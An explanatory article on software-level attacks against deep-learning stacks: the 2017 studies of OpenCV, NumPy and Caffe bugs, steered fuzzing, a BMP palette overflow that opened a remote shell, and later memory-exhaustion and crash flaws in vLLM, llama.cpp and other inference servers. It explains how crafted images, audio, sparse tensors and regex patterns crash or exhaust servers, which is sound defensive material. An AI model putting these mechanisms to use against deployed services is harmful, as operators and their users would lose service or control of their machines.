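# Denial-of-service, memory-exhaustion and control-flow hijacking attacks on deep-learning software

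## What are these attacks, and what software do they strike?

A deep-learning application, such as a chatbot or a program that names the bird in a photo, consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The model is mostly a large collection of numbers. The software reads the user's file, converts it to numbers, combines these with the model's numbers on a graphics processor (GPU) and sends back an answer. Much of this software is C and C++ code, and it has the same kinds of bugs as image viewers and web servers.

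Attackers can use those bugs to deny service or hijack control flow. A denial-of-service attack makes a program crash, hang or become too slow to use. Memory exhaustion is a type of denial of service in which the program tries to reserve more memory than the machine can provide. Control-flow hijacking changes which instructions the program runs next, and may let the attacker run their own code on the machine. The first studies of such attacks on machine-learning software appeared in 2017, when the typical target was an image classifier. By 2026 the targets included the servers that run large language models.

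### One photo, layer by layer

Suppose someone uploads a picture to a website that identifies birds in photos. The site passes the file to a media decoder, a library that unpacks formats such as JPEG. The decoder reads the picture's width and height from a header at the start of the file, reserves a matching block of memory and fills it with pixels. So the program has already acted on numbers that a stranger chose before any neural network runs.

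The pixels then go to the deep-learning framework, a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that supplies the building blocks for training and running neural networks. The framework packs them into a tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers with a declared shape. A common shape for image classifiers is 3 × 224 × 224 (three colours, 224 rows, 224 columns), which makes 150,528 numbers, or about 600 kilobytes at four bytes each. For each step of the model, the framework launches a GPU kernel, a function that runs on the graphics processor. The kernel's many threads use the tensor's shape to calculate which memory addresses to read and write. The last step produces one score per species, and the application looks up the name of the species with the highest score.

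In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) described this arrangement as three layers. The top layer, which developers usually see, contains the application's own logic, the model and its data. The framework is the middle layer. The bottom layer contains the packages the framework relies on: media decoders, numerical libraries such as NumPy, and code for reading stored models. They also measured three frameworks that were popular at the time.

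| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | What the dependency figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | over 887,000 | 97 | Python modules |
| Torch7 | over 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | over 127,000 | 137 | linked system libraries |

The dependency figures are not directly comparable, since a linked system library and a Python module are different things, and Caffe did not necessarily rely most heavily on other software among the three. Even so, a developer whose own model took up a page or two of code was shipping hundreds of thousands of lines written by other people, most of which that developer would never read.

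Those figures are for 2017. More recent studies have measured how many projects depend on vulnerable packages. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, found 482 different Python packages in 52 open-source language-model repositories. Among the repositories that had a dependency file, 75.8% listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reported a lower share, 49%, for finished applications. Neither percentage measures how many projects an attacker could break into, because a project may never call the faulty function, or may call it only on data that no outsider can influence.

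Bugs also collect where the framework's own layers meet. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how PyTorch handles an operation. A Python interface sets out which tensors are acceptable, a C++ dispatcher routes the operation to the right implementation for the hardware, and a kernel written in CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming GPUs) does the arithmetic. The lower code is built for speed and may rely on a higher layer to have checked the tensor. In one PyTorch operation, EmbeddingBag, the interface required a one-dimensional list of offsets with one-dimensional input, but the C++ code did not enforce this rule. Someone reading only one of the two layers would miss the mismatch. Such gaps can cause a crash or access to memory outside the tensor.

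GPU code is no safer. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove CUDA programs free of memory and threading errors. Of 740 implementations, the tool proved 84 safe, reported possible faults in 582 and was inconclusive on 74. But 648 of the 740 were generated instances from a single benchmark, so the result applies more to machine-written kernels than to those that ship with PyTorch.

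### What happens when a write goes too far

A running program's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. One region, the stack, holds short-lived data for the functions currently running. When one function calls another, the program also stores a return address on the stack, which is the location of the instruction to run after the called function finishes. Larger blocks of data, such as a decoded photo or a tensor, are usually stored in a different region, the heap, where the program requests space as it runs.

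A buffer is a block of memory set aside for one piece of data, usually with other data next to it. C and C++ do not automatically check that a write stays inside its buffer. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types, defines an out-of-bounds write as one that puts data past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer. The usual case is the buffer overflow, in which the data is too long for the buffer. Out-of-bounds writes are memory-safety errors, a wider family that also includes reading memory the program should not read. According to figures gathered in *CuFuzz* (2026), memory-safety errors account for 60–70% of vulnerabilities in Apple's iOS and macOS, 70% in Microsoft's products and 90% in Android. CUDA inherits the same lack of protection from C and C++.

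An invented example shows why one mistake can have such different results. A function classifies a photo, then copies the photo's caption from the file to print beside the label. The programmer reserved 8 bytes for the caption. The label occupies the next 8 bytes, and the return address occupies the 8 after that. The function copies however many bytes the file contains.

| Caption in the file | Caption buffer (bytes 0–7) | Label (bytes 8–15) | Return address (bytes 16–23) | Result |
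|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes | full | "sparrow" | correct | right answer |
| 16 bytes | full | "vulture" | correct | wrong answer, normal exit |
| 24 bytes, the last 8 random | full | garbage | points nowhere useful | crash |
| 24 bytes, the last 8 chosen with care | full | garbage | points to code the attacker picked | hijacked program |

Most accidents end as in the third row, where the function finishes, the processor jumps to an address that holds no usable instructions, and the operating system stops the program. The second row is harder to notice because the program ends normally and the log shows an ordinary request. If the function had copied the caption before classifying the photo, the true label would have replaced the forged one.

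Real memory layouts are more complicated than this, and compilers may reorder or pad the data. An overflow on the heap usually cannot reach a return address, but it can still overwrite other data, the memory manager's records, or a function pointer, which is a stored address that the program will later call.

For the fourth row, the attacker must know where the useful code is. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes that difficult by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. CWE classes ASLR as only one layer of defence, since exploits often use a second bug that discloses addresses. Whether ASLR was on is worth checking in any published demonstration. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) switched it off to corrupt the heap of Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families, and noted that a real attacker would also need an address leak. Other protections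 place a check value in front of the return address, or stop the processor from running instructions in data memory. When one of these catches an overflow, the program typically exits, which stops the hijack but still causes a denial of service.

### What an attacker gains, and where the attack enters

Stevens and colleagues sort successful exploits by outcome into misprediction (the service gives a wrong answer), denial of service (the service stops) and code execution (the attacker controls the host). Xiao and colleagues use much the same division, with the terms evasion, denial of service and system compromise. Code execution achieved over a network is called remote code execution. An attacker who can run code on the host can also stop the service or alter its answers. Not every attacker wants that much control. For example, a malware author may only want a sample classified as harmless.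 Stevens and colleagues point out that a bug that silently changes a result may suit an attacker better, because it is less likely to set off any defence.

The most obvious way to attack is through the data in a request, such as a photo, a sound file or a prompt. Xiao and colleagues considered an application safer if it reads only from a camera wired directly to it, but they noted that an attacker might still tamper with the camera or impersonate it to a cloud server. Attackers can also use training data, though this is slower. The researchers noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes decode the same file differently, so a person who looks through a training set may see one picture while the model learns from another.

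The model file is a third route of attack, and it has grown as more people download models trained by others. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined vulnerabilities associated with 289 models. It linked 237 to deserialisation, meaning the rebuilding of program objects from a file or message, and 59 to threats at run time (some models evidently fell under both headings). None had a backdoor threat. Deserialisation accounts for so many because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code while the objects are being rebuilt, so opening the file can trigger an attack without any memory error.

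An attacker may also be able to reach the network port of an inference server, a program such as vLLM or the llama.cpp server that answers requests with a trained model. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, the server loads the model, opens a port and waits for requests. For each request, it parses the message, creates a job, generates the answer and converts it back into text. Servers spread over several machines also exchange messages between those machines. Any code that reads these messages is a possible target, including code that runs before the model receives any input.

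### How adversarial examples differ

Adversarial examples, probably the most familiar attack on neural networks, are pictures with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause a model to misclassify them. They exploit a weakness in what the model has learned, so they would work even if the software had no bugs. Fixing every bug would stop the attacks described above, except those that misuse a feature working as designed, such as pickle's ability to run code.

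An attacker typically crafts an adversarial example by querying the model or building a stand-in for it, but exploiting a bug requires knowledge of the software. Stevens and colleagues produced a photo of a face that the computer-vision library OpenCV drew incorrectly and therefore failed to recognise, though Google Photos displayed it properly. After an automated search through 10.1 million variations of the original picture, the attack worked at the first attempt, and it did not depend on the learned model. An adversarial example also changes only the answer to its own input, whereas the Malheur bug let one malicious file alter the stored data for files that other people had submitted.

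Some researchers call attacks that exploit software bugs strictly more powerful than classic attacks such as adversarial examples. That is fair while the bug exists, but a patch can quickly end such an attack, and no comparable patch exists for adversarial examples.

### Language-model servers share their memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. To avoid repeating work, the server stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token of every active request. This store, the KV cache, sits in GPU memory and grows as the text gets longer. Servers also use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the running batch at each generation step, so that a short request does not have to wait for a long one to finish. Both techniques use the hardware more efficiently, but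 they also make different users' requests compete for the same memory and processor time. A user who sends enough long requests may slow down everyone else's without sending any malformed data.

### What a CVE and a CVSS score mean

Much of the evidence about these flaws comes from public records. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, its catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability it lists. People can use the CVE number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CWE lists types of weakness rather than individual cases. CWE (2025) ranks out-of-bounds write fifth among the most dangerous types, deserialisation of untrusted data fifteenth and allocation of resources without limits twenty-fifth.

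Many records carry a CVSS score, which measures severity from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring guide of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD's own scores cover only the innate features of a flaw, and leave out whether attackers are using it and how a given organisation has set up its systems. Where a vendor withholds the details, NVD analysts assume the worst, so a vulnerability with no published details gets a 10.0. Some scores come from whoever submitted the record, and others from the NVD. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer analyse every record, or routinely add its own score where the submitter had already given one.

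That decision was a response to a large number of vulnerability reports. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed that number. Far fewer vulnerabilities are exploited. Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August alone, but only 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They also found that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws, so a rising count for a product may reflect more intensive searching as much as worse code.

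CVE records can also leave out bugs. Stevens and colleagues obtained CVE numbers for the bugs that allowed code execution or denial of service, but not for those that only made a program give wrong answers. Maintainers marked many of the wrong-answer bugs as not worth fixing.

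## What did the first studies, in 2017, demonstrate?

Stevens and colleagues, from the University of Maryland, published their paper in January 2017. They most wanted to find the wrong-answer bugs that maintainers declined to fix. They assumed an attacker who can read the program's source code and submit some of its input, but cannot stop other people from submitting theirs. This attacker wants to change the program's output without anyone noticing. That November, Xiao and colleagues, from the security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, published a more conventional study, which searched the software used with Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch for bugs that could cause crashes or let an attacker break in.

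### Which parts of a learning program can fail?

Stevens and colleagues began with a general plan of a machine-learning program and asked what a bug in each part could do.

| Component | Its job | What can go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | turns a file into numbers | missing checks on the input | wrong answers, denial of service, code execution |
| Prediction | applies the model to those numbers | values too large or too small, undefined values, lost precision | a badly trained model, wrong answers |
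| Cost function | measures how far predictions are from the true labels | the same | a badly trained model, denial of service |
| Minimisation algorithm | adjusts the model to reduce that distance | the same | a badly trained model, denial of service |
| Model representation | stores the model between training and use | lost precision | a badly trained model, wrong answers |
| Clustering | groups similar samples without labels | values too large or too small, undefined values, lost precision | wrong groups |

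An outsider's data enters only through feature extraction, so every outside attack has to begin there, though the damage may appear at a later stage. For example, a computer returns NaN ("not a number") for a calculation with no valid answer, such as the logarithm of a negative number, and almost any arithmetic involving a NaN gives another NaN. If the cost function keeps returning NaN during training, the minimisation algorithm has no number to reduce and may run forever.

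The seven bugs the team later found were all in feature extraction or model representation. The table's entries for the other four components are hypothetical.

### Steered fuzzing

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. The team used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that makes small changes to a starting file, keeps the variants that reach new parts of the program's code, and changes those again. AFL detects crashes, but it does not detect when a face detector misses a face, because the program then exits normally.

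Stevens and colleagues got round this with a method they called steered fuzzing. For OpenCV, it worked as follows:

1. They started with a head-and-shoulders photo in which OpenCV correctly found a face.
2. They wrapped the code that reads the file in a handler. If a variant of the photo crashed this code, the handler made the program exit as though nothing had happened, so AFL ignored that variant.
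3. After the reading stage they allowed crashes again, and added a test to the program: if the detector had found no faces, the program deliberately accessed an invalid memory address and crashed.
4. They ran AFL, which now recorded a crash whenever a variant of the photo changed the detector's answer.

The fuzzer needed no changes. A person still had to choose which decision to test and look at the results, because a picture in which the face really had disappeared would cause the same crash. It therefore mattered that Google Photos still displayed the face that OpenCV missed.

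### Seven bugs

| Program | Flaw | Reported impact | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | releases the same block of memory twice | code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | corrupts the heap when releasing an image | denial of service | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | draws some valid JPEG files incorrectly | undetected face | none |
| libarchive, used by Malheur | mishandles some compressed archives | code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
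| Malheur | fails to check the bounds of a write | wrong clusters | none |
| Malheur | loses precision when converting numbers | none that the team could exploit | none |
| scikit-learn | loses precision with very large numbers | wrong predictions | none |

The paper describes images that crash the program by triggering the two OpenCV bugs with CVE numbers. For its claim of code execution, it cites other people's attacks on similar image-processing bugs and does not report the team running its own code through OpenCV.

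The team collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV and tested a simple defence, which was to open each file in a Python imaging library first and reject any that failed to load. Only seven passed, or 0.22% (the paper gives 0.0022%, apparently by mistake). The team also wrote that most of the crashing images were valid, which is hard to reconcile with the filter rejecting nearly all of them.

The filter did not protect against the picture with the undetected face, because that picture was a correctly formed JPEG. The method produced such a picture in all five trials. Stevens and colleagues had physical security systems in mind, but they demonstrated a file that evades detection. Someone walking past a camera cannot control how it encodes its pictures, so an intruder would also need a way to feed the system a file.

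For Malheur, the researchers steered AFL with a different test. Malheur keeps its numerical description of every malware sample in one block of memory, the feature matrix. The researchers made the program crash whenever a write strayed into that block, so AFL searched for archives that would overwrite it. Malheur's maintainer patched the program in March 2016 and the libarchive developers released their fix that May, both before the paper came out. The libarchive bug was much more widespread than Malheur itself because the library came with Linux and OS X. The researchers asked, but did not answer, whether the maintainers of a small analysis tool should have to worry about bugs in an archive library they did not write.

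AFL could not test Python programs, so the team found the scikit-learn bug by reading source code. Python can store very large whole numbers exactly, but its floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. Scikit-learn checked that training and test data had the same type, but NumPy could give both arrays the catch-all type "object", which hid the difference between the numbers inside. The team showed that replacing whole numbers with floating-point numbers in the training data drastically changed a linear regression model. To exploit this, an attacker would have to influence how the application represents its numbers in Python, which someone uploading a file usually cannot do.

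### Fifteen CVEs underneath three frameworks

Xiao and colleagues reported dozens of flaws, 15 of which had CVE numbers. They found the flaws mainly by ordinary fuzzing, but warned that coverage-guided fuzzers work poorly on neural networks because nearly every image takes the same path through the code.

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* lists 15 bugs, all in the frameworks' dependencies. Eleven are in OpenCV, and the other four are in NumPy, the audio module wave.py, and the image libraries JasPer and OpenEXR. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the list contains no bug in the frameworks' own code for running a neural network. An application built on Caffe was exposed because Caffe used OpenCV to open pictures. The threat is listed as a crash or denial of service for 12 of the 15 bugs.

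### A sound file that hangs the classifier

NumPy's `pad` function makes an array longer, for example to bring a short sound clip up to the length a model expects. In one mode, it fills the new space with a mirror image of the existing values. It does not repeat the value at the edge, so three values a, b, c can supply two mirrored values on each side (c, b before and b, a after). If the caller wants more, the function pads in rounds. The variable `safe_pad` holds the most it can add in one round, which is one less than the array's length, and the loop continues while the padding still needed is greater than `safe_pad`.

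With an empty array, `safe_pad` starts at −1. The padding still needed is always greater than that, and adding a negative amount brings the function no closer to finishing, so the loop never ends. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this by using specially made sound files to hang Urban Sound Classification, a sample TensorFlow application.

In August 2017 a short patch by Shcherbina (2017), in *BUG*, made the function raise an error when called to mirror an empty array. The version in openSUSE's *CVE-2017-12852-pad-empty-array-infinite-loop.patch* checks each dimension separately and still accepts an empty one if it needs no padding. NumPy listed a fix in its notes for version 1.13.3.

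The bug has a CVSS score of 7.5, or high, in OSV's *CVE-2017-12852* (2017), an entry in an open vulnerability database, but the Linux distribution's entry, Debian's *CVE-2017-12852*, lists it as having "Negligible security impact". The score is for a case where a stranger can reach the function over a network and stop the program completely. Debian's judgement is reasonable for the many programs that use NumPy but never pad a stranger's data, while the higher rating is closer to the truth for a public sound classifier.

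### A bitmap that writes outside its buffer

A BMP image file usually stores its rows from bottom to top, so OpenCV's decoder fills memory from the last row backwards. It calculated the last row's position by multiplying the number of rows minus one by the number of bytes in a row.

Both numbers were 32-bit integers, which cannot hold values above about 2.1 billion. A larger product can wrap round to a negative number, just as 10 × 20 comes out as −56 with 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. If the result is negative, the decoder writes the picture's pixels to memory before the start of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there. Alekhin (2017), in *imgcodesc*, used a wider integer type for the multiplication and made similar repairs to OpenCV's decoders for several other formats.

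Xiao and colleagues argued that an attacker could use this write to replace the classification result, but they did not demonstrate it in the paper. The write happens while the program is decoding the picture, before there is a classification result to replace. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt data that stays in memory, such as the list of label names, or change which code runs afterwards. Xiao and colleagues mentioned the second possibility, suggesting that a hijacked program might skip parts of the model or run them in a different order. They also noted that it is hard to tell a deliberate misclassification from the mistakes of a poorly trained model, so a successful forgery could go unnoticed.

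OpenCV's developers also added a general check on image size. Before reserving memory, the function that loads a picture now rejects anything wider or taller than 2²⁰ (about a million) pixels, or with more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) pixels in total. LBerger (2018) exceeded the limit with a test picture of 60,000 × 40,000 pixels, and got round it by changing the source code. The check alone would not have fixed the multiplication bug, because the largest permitted colour picture, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 3.2 billion bytes, too many for a 32-bit integer.

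In March 2018 the check itself was reported as a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2018-7713* (2018) states that an attacker could cause a denial of service by submitting a picture that fails the check. The entry is marked as disputed, with a note that the failure raises an ordinary C++ exception, which the calling program can catch. Debian's *CVE-2018-7712* classes the matching report about image height as a "non-issue" to be handled by applications that use OpenCV. Still, an oversized picture will make an application exit if it doesn't catch the exception, even though no memory is corrupted.

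### A colour table that opens a shell

Some BMP files contain a palette, which is a list of the picture's colours, and store each pixel as a position in that list. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each. The decoder read the number of colours to copy from the file's header without checking that it was 256 or less, so a larger number made it write past the end of the reserved space.

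This kind of overflow initially reaches only neighbouring memory. It is far more useful to an attacker if that memory holds a pointer through which the program later writes, because replacing the pointer lets the attacker choose where that write goes. Xiao and colleagues reported that the palette bug let them write to arbitrary addresses. They used it to make `cpp_classification`, a sample image classifier supplied with Caffe, open a remote shell, a command line for controlling the machine from elsewhere. This was the most serious attack demonstrated in either 2017 paper. Xiao and colleagues did not report whether address randomisation (ASLR) was on, so it is unclear how much harder the attack would have been on a well-protected server.

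A co-author, Kang Li, gave more detail in a conference talk in 2018. Li, in *Reverse Engineering AI Models*, showed the Caffe classifier's response to four versions of a bulldog picture:

- It labelled the original a French bulldog, with a score of 0.51.
- It crashed on the second version.
- For the third, it printed "flyingpig", a category the attackers had made up, with a score of 0.98.
- The fourth opened a shell on the machine.

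The forged answer that the 2017 paper had argued was possible, but had not demonstrated, did eventually appear. Li's slides do not identify the bug that produced it or show whether the neural network ran at all, so the result is not evidence that the bitmap write could forge an answer.

Li also described an attack on a small web service, in which an uploaded picture with code hidden inside made the server connect back to the attacker and give them a shell. The server ran Caffe's sample classifier with a standard public model and OpenCV 2.4.13.4, which Li called the latest stable version as of late September 2017. The slides identify the bug as CVE-2017-12603. Mariš (2017), in *CVE-2017-12603 opencv*, had logged it for the software company Red Hat that August as an invalid write in `getBytes`. That function also copies the palette, so this is very probably the palette bug. The 2017 paper lists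 the threat from CVE-2017-12603 only as "crash". An attack on an inference server in 2026 would also go through a media decoder.

To get the shell, the attacker had to write the file's header. A camera wired directly to its classifier writes its own headers, so this attack would fail there. Xiao and colleagues warned, however, that someone could get around this by tampering with the camera or impersonating it to a cloud server.

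### Did OpenCV's developers confirm the earlier bugs?

The two teams disagreed about who had found real vulnerabilities in OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues wrote that the maintainers had acknowledged three of their bugs and would deal with them in future releases. Xiao and colleagues replied that OpenCV developers had confirmed their findings and patched many of them, whereas the earlier team "did not find or release vulnerabilities that are confirmed by OpenCV developers".

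Records from outside both teams give the second group some support. In *Bug#872043*, Bonaccorso (2017) wrote for Debian that the people who reported CVE-2016-1516 were not helping OpenCV's developers identify the problem and had not replied to several reminders. In *CVE-2016-1516 opencv*, Red Hat's record of the same bug, Mariš (2017) described the effect as a crash, although the CVE entry mentions arbitrary code execution. Red Hat rated the impact low and closed the report without planning a fix.

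OpenCV version 3.3.1 eventually fixed CVE-2016-1516, according to GitHub's *GHSA-cvhw-2593-5j2q* (2021), which links to a specific change in OpenCV's code. GitHub's *GHSA-w96g-3p64-63wr*, which covers one of the overflows that Xiao and colleagues found, links to the same change. The earlier team may therefore have found a real fault that developers could locate only after the later reports, or whoever updated the record may simply have assumed the two were related.

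The dispute covers only OpenCV. The maintainers of libarchive and Malheur had patched the bugs that Stevens and colleagues reported to them.

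## How can one bad input crash a program or use up its memory?

Xiao and colleagues listed a crash or denial of service as the threat from most of the bugs they reported in 2017, and such bugs are still common in inference servers. A single request can stop a server by tripping an internal check, making the program access memory it isn't allowed to use, starting an endless loop, or making the program reserve more memory than the machine has. Most of the recent examples come from vLLM, a popular open-source server whose developers publish many advisories.

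### A failed check

Programs contain checks for conditions that should never occur, such as two tensors with incompatible shapes. In C++ code, a failed check often ends the process at once. In Python, it usually raises an exception, which passes up through the calling functions and ends the process if none of them handles it. A server keeps running after a bad request if it catches the exception and returns an error to the user who sent the request, but it may stop if the exception occurs in the engine, which runs the model for all users.

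A one-pixel image could crash vLLM when it served models based on Idefics3, a design for models that take both images and text as input. The summary in OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) refers to "ambiguous dimensions". Some libraries store an image as colours × rows × columns and others as rows × columns × colours, and software may infer the order from the position of the 3, the number of colours. A one-pixel colour image stored the second way has the shape 1 × 1 × 3, which could also be a single-colour image with one row and three columns. Inferring the wrong order would explain the mismatched tensors that caused the crash. Version 0.12.0 fixed the bug.

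In another flaw, vLLM could also be crashed with text alone, so blocking image uploads would not have helped. The server marks the place of each image in a prompt with special placeholder tokens, and users could type these tokens into a text prompt. According to the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, vLLM then looked for the dimensions of an image that did not exist, and the resulting error could end the process running the model. The flaw was present from version 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0.

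Some servers also accept embeddings, which are tensors that another program has already computed from a picture or text. In CVE-2025-62372, vLLM checked how many dimensions such a tensor had but not the length of each one, so a tensor of the wrong shape passed the check and later crashed the engine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) suggests that people who cannot upgrade either use an API key to restrict access to trusted users or switch off every type of input except text.

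### An invalid memory access

If a program tries to use a memory address that the operating system has not given it, the processor raises a fault and the operating system normally ends the program. Python code rarely uses such an address by itself, but the C++ and GPU code underneath PyTorch can.

A malformed sparse tensor can crash a program. A sparse tensor stores only the nonzero values and their positions. To expand it into an ordinary tensor, the program reserves space for the full shape, fills it with zeros and writes each value at its position. If a position is negative or too large, the program writes outside the tensor's memory. PyTorch can check the positions first, but this check is off by default.

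vLLM expanded sparse tensors from users without turning the check on. It took the developers several attempts to fix this. After the first report, CVE-2025-62164, they switched off the feature that accepts such tensors unless an operator asked for it. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) points out that this left the cause in place, so servers with the feature enabled were still exposed to crashes, and possibly to memory corruption, until version 0.13.0. A later version turned PyTorch's check on while it loaded each tensor. But the check has a single on-off setting for the whole process, and a request can contain several tensors that vLLM loads at the same time:

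1. The code loading tensor A notes that the check is off and turns it on.
2. The code loading tensor B also turns it on.
3. The code for A finishes and restores the setting it noted, which is "off".
4. The code for B carries on with no check.

Version 0.26.0 closed this gap, according to an entry in NixOS's *vLLM* listings.

The llama.cpp project had a more serious bug in November 2026, in the RPC server that lets one computer do calculations for a model running on another. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the code that copies tensors. Without logging in, an attacker could use it to crash the server or run code. The bug's CVSS score of 9.3 is higher than that of any pure denial-of-service bug here because the attacker may get control of the machine.

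### A loop that does not end

vLLM had a bug much like the NumPy padding loop of 2017. The security fixes in its notes for version 0.25.0 include one for an infinite loop in `split_audio` when a recording contains NaN samples. The function cuts long recordings into pieces that a speech model can handle. Such functions usually look for a quiet moment to cut at by comparing the loudness of each short stretch with the quietest so far. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the search may never find a quiet moment. If the program then falls back on position zero, it will cut at the start of the recording over and over. This explanation is likely but not documented.

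A loop that would eventually end can also take far too long. vLLM lets a caller require that the answer match a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits, a hyphen, two digits". Before generating anything, the server converts the pattern into a table of states that lists which characters may come next. For some patterns with repetition nested inside repetition, the number of states grows exponentially. If it doubles with each extra element, 40 elements give about a trillion states. One of the two components vLLM could use for this did not check the pattern, and the other rejected certain constructions but did not estimate how much work a pattern would require. NixOS reports that before version 0.24.0, a single request could hang a worker indefinitely.

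Slower growth is also harmful if the input is long. If the work grows with the square of the input's length, a prompt 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as much work. OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025) records an inefficient algorithm in vLLM's code for the Phi-4 multimodal model, which version 0.8.5 fixed.

A hang can be harder to notice than a crash. The process still exists and may use all of its processor time, so a monitor that only checks whether the program is running will report no problem.

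### A size that the attacker declares

The last mechanism needs no invalid address and no endless loop. The program reads a size from the input and reserves that much memory.

A JPEG file stores its height and width as two 16-bit numbers, which take up four bytes in total whatever the picture's size. The largest value for each is 65,535, and a header with both at the maximum describes a picture of about 4.29 billion pixels. The decoder needs three bytes per pixel, one for each colour, which comes to 12.9 GB. Neural networks usually work with fractions, so the application then converts each byte to a four-byte floating-point number, and the converted picture takes up 51.5 GB. If the program still has the original bytes in memory, the total is 64.4 GB.

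The file can be small. An attacker can send a header followed by very little data, or a complete picture in a single colour. PNG compression can shrink uniform data by a factor of about a thousand, so 12.9 GB of white pixels would fit in a file of roughly 13 MB. The complete picture is usually more effective because Linux typically supplies physical memory only when a program first writes to it, so a decoder that stops early in a cut-off file may have reserved 12.9 GB but used hardly any.

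The obvious defence is to check the dimensions before reserving memory. OpenCV's limit of 2³⁰ pixels would stop this picture, but a colour picture just under the limit takes up 12.9 GB as 32-bit numbers, which is too much for many machines if several arrive together. Pillow, the usual Python library for opening images, is stricter. By default it warns about pictures of more than about 89 million pixels and refuses those with more than twice that number, so the largest picture it accepts needs about 2.1 GB as 32-bit numbers.

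CVE-2026-116177, a memory-exhaustion flaw in vLLM, involved Pillow's limit. Ferris (2026) explains in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that, on startup, the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of Nvidia models that read pictures, changed `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`, the variable that holds this limit. Ferris does not give the new value, but memory was then allocated "without bound", which suggests that the code turned the limit off. An attacker could exhaust the server's memory with a crafted image, without logging in. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and has a CVSS score of 7.5.

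Whoever wrote that line probably wanted the model to accept large, legitimate pictures such as scanned documents. But the variable, like PyTorch's check on sparse tensors, applies to the whole process, so one model's code could remove a protection that other code in the same server relied on. A server that never loaded a Nemotron-VL model would probably have kept the limit, even if it ran an affected version.

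The notes for vLLM 0.25.0 list a fix for image "decompression-bomb" denial of service, which is very likely this flaw. A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous size. The release was almost certainly months old by late October, when Ferris wrote that vLLM had patched the flaw that week. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026), a record from August, already lists the next version, 0.26.0, as the fix for a different bug. Operators who had upgraded over the summer were therefore probably safe before most people heard of the problem.

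Other servers have had comparable flaws. LMDeploy, a server from the Chinese InternLM project, uses a proxy to connect machines that share the work of running one model. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach one of the proxy's addresses could exhaust its memory without logging in. This flaw also scored 7.5. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) reports a denial-of-service flaw in SGLang versions up to 0.5.19. The faulty function is in the scheduler, which decides what the server runs next, so every user depends on the scheduler.

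### The same arithmetic with other inputs

Any format that can represent a lot of data in a few bytes has this problem. The audio figure in the table comes from a vLLM advisory, and the others are calculated from made-up but plausible inputs.

| Input | What the attacker chooses | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 65,535 × 65,535 pixels, three colours | 12.9 GB as bytes, 51.5 GB as 32-bit numbers |
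| Sparse tensor | a shape of 100,000 × 100,000, with almost no values | 40 GB once expanded |
| Video | 10,000 frames of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | 62 GB as bytes |
| Compressed audio | a 25 MB Opus file | 14.9 GB as 32-bit numbers |
| Token probabilities | 100,000 tokens, with a score for each of 150,000 possible tokens | 60 GB as 32-bit numbers |

The sparse tensor in the table would pass PyTorch's check, because all its positions are valid. The check prevents writes outside the tensor but doesn't limit the tensor's size. A server has to limit the size separately, ideally by comparing the declared shape with the one the model expects.

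By default, vLLM took at most 32 frames from a video file, but a caller could also send frames as comma-separated JPEG images, and the function that split them up did not apply this limit, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026). Version 0.19.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-34755. NVD's *CVE-2026-5497 Detail* describes what appears to be the same flaw in the same function, so a count of CVE numbers would probably include it twice.

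Unlike the picture with a false header, the audio file actually contains all that sound. At the usual Opus rate of 48,000 samples per second, 14.9 GB is about 21 and a half hours of single-channel audio. A silent recording of that length can fit into 25 MB because silence compresses extremely well. vLLM limited uploads to 25 MB, but according to an entry in NixOS's *vLLM* listings, the limit applied to the compressed file, not the decoded sound.

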